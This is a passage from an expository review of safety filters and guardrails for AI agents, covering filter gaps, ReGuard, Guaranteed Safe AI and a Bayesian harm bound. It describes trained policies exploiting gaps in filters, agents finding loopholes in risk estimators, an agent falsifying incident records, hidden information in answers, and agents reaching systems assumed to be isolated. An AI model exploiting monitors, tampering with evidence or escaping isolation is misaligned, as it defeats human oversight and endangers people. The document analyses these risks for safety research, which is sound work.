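No safe controller can earn a reward above −219.4, so the policies that earned −208.2 and −187.5 must have left the safe region. Both trained behind filters with large gaps, and they went through those gaps in almost every run. This fits the critics' prediction that a policy will use a gap that increases its reward. But using these gaps may have taken little skill, since the reward lies just past the limit. The paper gives no result for an untrained policy behind the same filters, so the table can't show how much of the failure came from training.

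The frozen filter is better evidence that policies don't find the gaps. Its new policy trained from scratch and had a strong incentive to find a gap, but broke the limit in only about 1 run in 5,000. This is less reassuring because the researchers kept the safest of three late checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from each training run, which could hide a policy that had just begun to exploit the filter. The system also has only two state variables, so its filter was unusually easy to learn.

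Training behind the filter also made the system safer in one comparison. When the researchers trained the policy without the filter's corrections and then filtered its actions, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 97.5%. They suggest that such a policy proposes more unsafe actions, which makes a good filter harder to learn.

Two other studies trained policies behind learned filters. Oh and colleagues deployed each policy with the filter it had trained behind, but they studied how much reward such a policy can earn, not whether a stronger policy finds more gaps. In the touchdown game of *Turning Safety into Competence*, a robot that commits a violation loses, so each robot had a reason to drive its opponent into gaps in the opponent's filter but no reason to exploit gaps in its own.

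### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained policies of increasing strength against one fixed, imperfect robot filter and counted how often each entered the filter's gaps. The critics' central claim, that stronger optimizers find gaps more reliably, is therefore untested for learned safety filters on robots. The closest result comes from Saunders and colleagues, whose Road Runner agent found the flaw in its fixed Blocker, but that filter imitated a person's vetoes instead of computing a safety value.

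The experiment would not be expensive. The simulated car of Nakamura and colleagues would suit it, because a grid computation shows exactly which states its filter wrongly accepts. It could run as follows:

1. Train a latent filter from images, compute its gaps on the grid, and freeze it.
2. Choose one reward that is highest inside some of the gaps and another, as a control, that is highest well inside the true safe set.
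3. Train policies behind the filter on each reward, with several network sizes and many random seeds. Save them at regular intervals from the first random actions to tens of millions of steps.
4. Test every saved policy, not just the safest, and count how often it enters a gap, whether or not it then crashes.
5. Run the same policies behind a second filter, trained on the same data from a different random start.

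The learning algorithm has to let the policy adapt to the filter, so it should record the actions the policy proposes, not the ones the filter executes. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from their current policy's own actions must do this anyway.

About 0.4% of the states that the car's filter accepted were unsafe. A policy that spread its time evenly over the accepted states would therefore be in one of these gaps for about 39 of every 10,000 steps. If training doubled that rate, the increase would be easy to see.

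If the critics are right, the rate will rise with training when exploiting the gaps earns more reward, and stay flat or fall under the control reward. If it stays flat under both rewards, either the gaps are too hard to find by trial and error or the policy has learned from the overrides to avoid them. Testing policies that are given a map of the gaps could distinguish these two explanations.

The second filter would show what a policy has learned. If the policy enters the gaps of both filters equally often, it has probably just moved closer to the edge of the safe set, where learned filters tend to make similar mistakes, and a wider margin should help. If it mostly enters the gaps of its own filter, it has learned that filter's particular errors, and a second filter added only at deployment would catch many of the unsafe actions that the first one accepts.

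A simpler version could start from the frozen filter in *FAITH*. The researchers would only have to train new policies for much longer and report the violations at every checkpoint.

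## Whether a filter's model can cover a general-purpose agent

Each filter in these experiments protected one machine doing one job, and its designers could describe failures or show them in labelled pictures. A general-purpose agent may write and run programs, send messages, spend money or advise a stranger. The proof that a valid filter holds against every task policy also covers such an agent, but only if someone can specify a state, a failure set, a fallback policy and a bound on the disturbances.

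### What replaces distance and speed

| | Braking car | Agent that writes and runs code | Agent that talks to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Files, running programs, passwords, and the condition of every machine it can reach | The conversation so far, and what the listener knows, believes and intends |
| Action | One number, the acceleration | Any command or program | Any sentence |
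| Failure set | Distance below zero | Lost data, a leaked password, damage to someone else's system | Harm to the listener or to others, perhaps weeks later |
| Fallback policy | Full braking | Undo the last changes and suspend the program | Refuse, or hand over to a person |
| Disturbances | Slopes and worn brakes, up to a stated limit | Other users, and undiscovered bugs in other people's software | Whatever the listener does next |

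If braking at 4 m/s² is enough, braking harder is enough too, so the car's filter only has to find one cut-off. Text has no such order, and two commands that differ by one character can do completely different things. The Llama 3 language models build their output from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That allows about 10⁵¹ different outputs of ten tokens.

Stopping is also less safe for software than for the car. A stationary car won't hit the wall, so the filter can guarantee safety indefinitely by stopping it. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and it can't take back a message it has already sent.

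The disturbance bound is even harder to set. Suppose a coding agent sends an ordinary request to another company's server, and the server has a bug that nobody has discovered. The world model would need the server's code to predict the result. The designers could instead assume that any message to an outside machine could have any effect there, but then the filter would block every such message.

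These problems come more from the agent's generality than from its use of language. For example, if a shopping agent only has to keep a cart under budget, its state is a few numbers and its failure set can be written as one inequality.

### A guardrail trained on consequences

Developers call a filter around a language model a *guardrail*. Most guardrails classify input or output text and block whatever looks harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues object in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that harm depends on what an output leads to, and that blocking can itself be dangerous. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a fast car near an obstacle causes a crash. They built a guardrail called ReGuard that predicts consequences and has a fallback policy. Two members of the team, Bajcsy and Fisac, had earlier worked out the theory for chatbots.

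ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It receives a text description of the situation, such as the car's position and its distance from each obstacle, and chooses a reply. A simulator turns the reply into a physical action and returns the new safety margin, which is negative after a failure. Training then adjusts the model's score for that reply using nearly the same formula as the latent safety filters on robots, but the margin comes from the simulator's true state instead of a classifier. In the driving tests, an extended version also gives credit for reaching a goal.

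A language model already assigns a score to every possible next token, and the researchers train those scores to serve as safety values. The same network can then act as both the monitor, which rejects any proposed action with a negative score, and the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest score. A model that optimizes only for safety can drift into gibberish, so during training the researchers limit its choices to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability.

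In the main test, a simulated car drives at constant speed along a road three metres wide, past two round obstacles. At each step, the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't brake, so the fallback has to find a way past the obstacles. The researchers first let each system steer by itself:

| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
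| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performs nearly as well as the filter that reads the true state, even though its only input is text. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

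ReGuard was much weaker as a monitor. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback would recover, but it also accepted 44% of those from which the fallback would fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that the network overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

ReGuard also worked with larger language models as the task policy, without retraining or access to those models' weights. It raised the success rate more than any other practical guardrail tested. A classifier in the style of Llama Guard, an established text filter, had a lower failure rate, but only because its fallback was to end the simulation. Pairing this classifier with a good steering policy barely helped, because it had learned to recognize actions that cause an immediate crash, and by the time it flagged one, the car often could no longer avoid crashing.

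In the shopping test, an agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. The untrained model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts could easily be chance.

A third test comes closer to an agent that talks to people. The guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. With the driver alone, 44.9% of runs succeeded and 54.7% failed. When ReGuard gave advice at dangerous moments, 64.2% succeeded and 25.4% failed. A second driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, so ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capital letters. Successes rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of runs still failed. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured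 how well it could persuade. It also had to persuade only one fixed program, whose reactions vary far less than people's.

None of these tests shows whether an agent would exploit the guardrail. The guarded models were off-the-shelf, and the researchers did not train them behind ReGuard or reward them for getting past it. Judging by the 44% figure, a policy trained behind ReGuard would have many errors to discover. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they point to statistical methods that could provide one after training.

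Their recipe also needs a simulator that reliably detects whether each run ended in harm, which they call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A road with two obstacles is easy to simulate, but a simulator for an agent that may do anything on the internet would have to model the internet and the people on it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A much more ambitious programme tries to extend proofs to such agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a common name to several proposals that combine a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification states which effects are acceptable, so it serves the same purpose as a failure set. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Russell is one of the paper's seventeen authors.

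The authors want such certificates because testing can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Like the proof for a valid filter, the certificate doesn't depend on how the AI was built.

Their definition requires the world model to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to *over-approximate* those effects, which means allowing for more outcomes than can really happen, as a loose disturbance bound does. The model is *sound* if the real outcome is always among those it allows. The allowed outcomes can also be a plain list of possibilities.

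Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They would instead have the world model list possible behaviours, without probabilities, and have the verifier check them all. Probabilities based on past behaviour can also become outdated. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

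The method suits a car near pedestrians, because a limit on how fast a person can run is enough to bound where that person could be one second later. It is less helpful for conversation. If the model includes every action a listener could take after hearing a sentence, some of those actions are harmful, so the filter blocks every sentence.

Some specifications are also harder to write than others. The paper notes that engineers routinely write them for collision avoidance and medical devices, then considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the listener's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

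One suggestion in the paper answers part of the critics' case against filters. For models derived from physics, the paper proposes specifying that the system must stay where the theory is known to be accurate. A designer can likewise add the conditions where a world model is not valid to the failure set, so that the filter stops an agent from steering into them. This requires a monitor that can recognize those conditions. The robot filters that measured disagreement between predictors were meant to do this, but they missed the slippery zone because all the predictors were wrong in the same way.

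The paper also allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it errs with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is safe according to the model for n steps, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. That value of ε has to hold for the policy in question, which may favour situations the model handles badly.

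Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up a programme to pursue the idea. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* widened the kinds of guarantee the programme would consider. Besides sound bounds, it accepted estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computing, provided that their training includes an adversary. This goal is easier to reach but gives less protection, because at any given time such an estimate may miss a whole class of outcomes, including some that an agent could exploit.

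### The argument over world models

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has just moved the original problem "around a bit". Its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong.

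Andrew Dickson makes a longer case, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. He points out that engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered errors in the program, not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. He doubts that anyone can measure the world in enough detail to set a model's starting conditions correctly, and he doesn't expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people. Better AI might make proofs easier to find, but he thinks the hardest work is writing the model and the specification first. He also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

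That last doubt applies to a system's boundaries as well as its parts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached real systems during tests that were assumed to be isolated from them. These cases show that an assumption of isolation can be false, but none of the agents used a proof to get past a filter.

In the reply, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, grants that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model has to be accurate, not exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions.

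Ammann's example is a test for whether a virus can infect people. Dickson thinks this would take a simulation of the whole body. Ammann would instead compare each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect a person, whatever else happens in the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they too have to enter cells. She admits the test isn't possible yet.

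Where even a rough model may be wrong, Ammann relies on a second layer, a monitor that checks the model's predictions. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody had proved a limit on the error from this simplification, but a monitor could compare the ball's actual path with the predicted one and hand over to a backup controller when they differ. Like the adaptive filter for robots, such a monitor reacts only after a prediction has failed.

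In her reply, Ammann also addresses the worry that a clever AI could hide something harmful inside an answer that passes the check. She proposes that the verifier prove both that the answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. This limits the agent's influence without requiring anyone to understand its intentions. But many useful tasks have more than one good answer. If 1,024 programs all meet a specification, the agent's choice among them carries up to ten bits, and it gets a new choice with every task. For such cases, Ammann suggests capping the amount of information instead.

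Her account of where the approach applies narrows the dispute considerably. She thinks it best suits fields that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She hopes to reach wide coverage through many narrow applications, each with its own model. That is a reasonable plan for replacing general-purpose agents in some kinds of work, but it doesn't give one agent a filter for everything it might do.

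A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the same point, asking how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This matters because the proposal is partly aimed at AI systems that could manipulate the people who talk to them. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems took on only tasks with verifiable answers.

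Dalrymple defends loose models by arguing that a loose bound can still be safe. If the bound is too weak to justify confidence in an AI system, the system stays contained and the project fails by producing nothing useful. This follows from the definition of soundness, but the protection lasts only as long as developers accept the refusal, and a filter that blocks nearly everything gives them a strong reason to switch it off.

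Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more hopefully, that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because the AI in the scenarios that worry them most would need to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a filter's model has to be right about every plan the agent might try, while the agent needs only one that works. The Road Runner agent's knowledge, for example, would not have been enough to build a better filter.

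### A bound when nobody knows the true model

A filter can keep many models and act on the most worrying one that the evidence still supports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a guarantee. They compare it to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee can never underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest estimate that any member gives, whereas a majority vote may overrule the member who is right.

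The method weighs theories by how plausible they are. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule after each observation to give a *posterior* probability. The filter ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if the probability of harm under any kept theory exceeds a chosen threshold.

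Let w be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the risk of error that the designers accept. The main result is that if α is smaller than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof is short:

1. Take the number 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. It starts at 1/w, and new observations never raise it on average.
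2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ·w.
4. Since α is smaller than δ·w, the true theory always passes the test for being kept, and the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true one.

Because this result covers "every proposed action", it is as strong as the proof for a valid filter, unlike the statistical certificates that cover only actions like those in a test sample.

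For the braking car, let four theories disagree about the brakes, and suppose that some test drives have led to these posteriors:

| Brakes deliver | Posterior | Safe distance at 10 m/s | Kept at α = 0.1 | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 60% | 10 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.5 m/s² | 30% | 11.1 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 m/s² | 8% | 12.5 m | No | Yes | Yes |
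| 3 m/s² | 2% | 16.7 m | No | No | Yes |
| Distance the filter requires | | | 11.1 m | 12.5 m | 16.7 m |

If the four theories began with equal priors and the designers accept a 5% risk, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. Only the last column qualifies. The filter must therefore reserve 16.7 m because of a theory that now has a probability of 2%. With more theories, each gets a smaller prior and α has to shrink in proportion, so the filter has to guard against even less likely dangers.

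Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for data sampled independently from one fixed source. In that case the true theory eventually dominates, and after enough data the filter can rely on a single cautious theory. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's own choices also affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent.

### The exploding slot machine

The team tested the idea on a row of ten slot machines. Each of ten features is either present or absent on a machine, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is one theory. The agent sees the features, tries machines for up to 25 rounds and learns from the payouts, which contain random noise. Any payout above a set limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the machines that pay the most are also the most dangerous. The researchers chose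 this rule to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

They ran 10,000 games for each of several filters and thresholds. With α near 1, the filter kept few theories, rarely refused a machine and let many explode. With α near 0, it refused almost every machine, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as a simpler filter that averages over all the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear practical reason to prefer the cautious filter. Its advantage is the theorem, but with 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% risk of error, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005, where the agent hardly gets to play.

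A threshold that sounds strict can also allow a large risk to build up over many rounds. A comparison filter used the true theory to block any machine with more than a 10% chance of exploding. Explosions were still common, because 25 rounds at a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

The researchers also checked how often the filter's estimate of harm was at least as high as the true probability. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high rate came from the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the filter usually underestimated the danger. In this game, dangerous machines give the highest rewards, so a reward-seeking agent would mostly choose actions whose danger the filter underestimates.

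### Loopholes in the risk estimate

The theorem assumes that the filter calculates every posterior exactly, which is possible with 1,024 theories. For a general-purpose agent, Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for the most worrying plausible theory. If the search misses that theory, the filter underestimates the harm. An undertrained adversary causes the same one-sided error in a game-based filter.

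An agent that trains behind the filter could learn to exploit such errors. One of the paper's open problems is how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The slot-machine experiment could not test for this, because its filter had no approximation errors and its agent did not learn from refusals.

The agent might also interfere with the evidence. Suppose the filter learns about harm from a record, such as incident reports, and has one theory that predicts actual harm and another that predicts recorded harm. While the record is accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so the filter can't learn which one to use to judge actions. If the agent falsifies the record, the new data will favour the wrong theory. However, the paper notes that with a small enough α, the filter very probably keeps both theories until the agent first tampers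 with the record. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the filter can refuse that first attempt.

All of this requires the true theory to be among those the filter considers, with a prior above zero. If it is missing, the independent-data version settles on whichever theories come closest to the truth on the data seen so far. Those theories can still be badly wrong about untried actions, which an agent looking for reward may take. Bengio and colleagues hope that theories covering only part of the world could relax this requirement.

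A forum essay on this result, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, says that many safety proofs put the danger outside a boundary that someone must then enforce. It asks whether anyone can enforce it without assuming what the proof was meant to establish. This is possible for the braking car, because a mechanic can measure the brakes without relying on the filter or the agent. But nobody has an equivalent measurement to show that the list of theories includes the true one when an agent deals with people and unfamiliar software.
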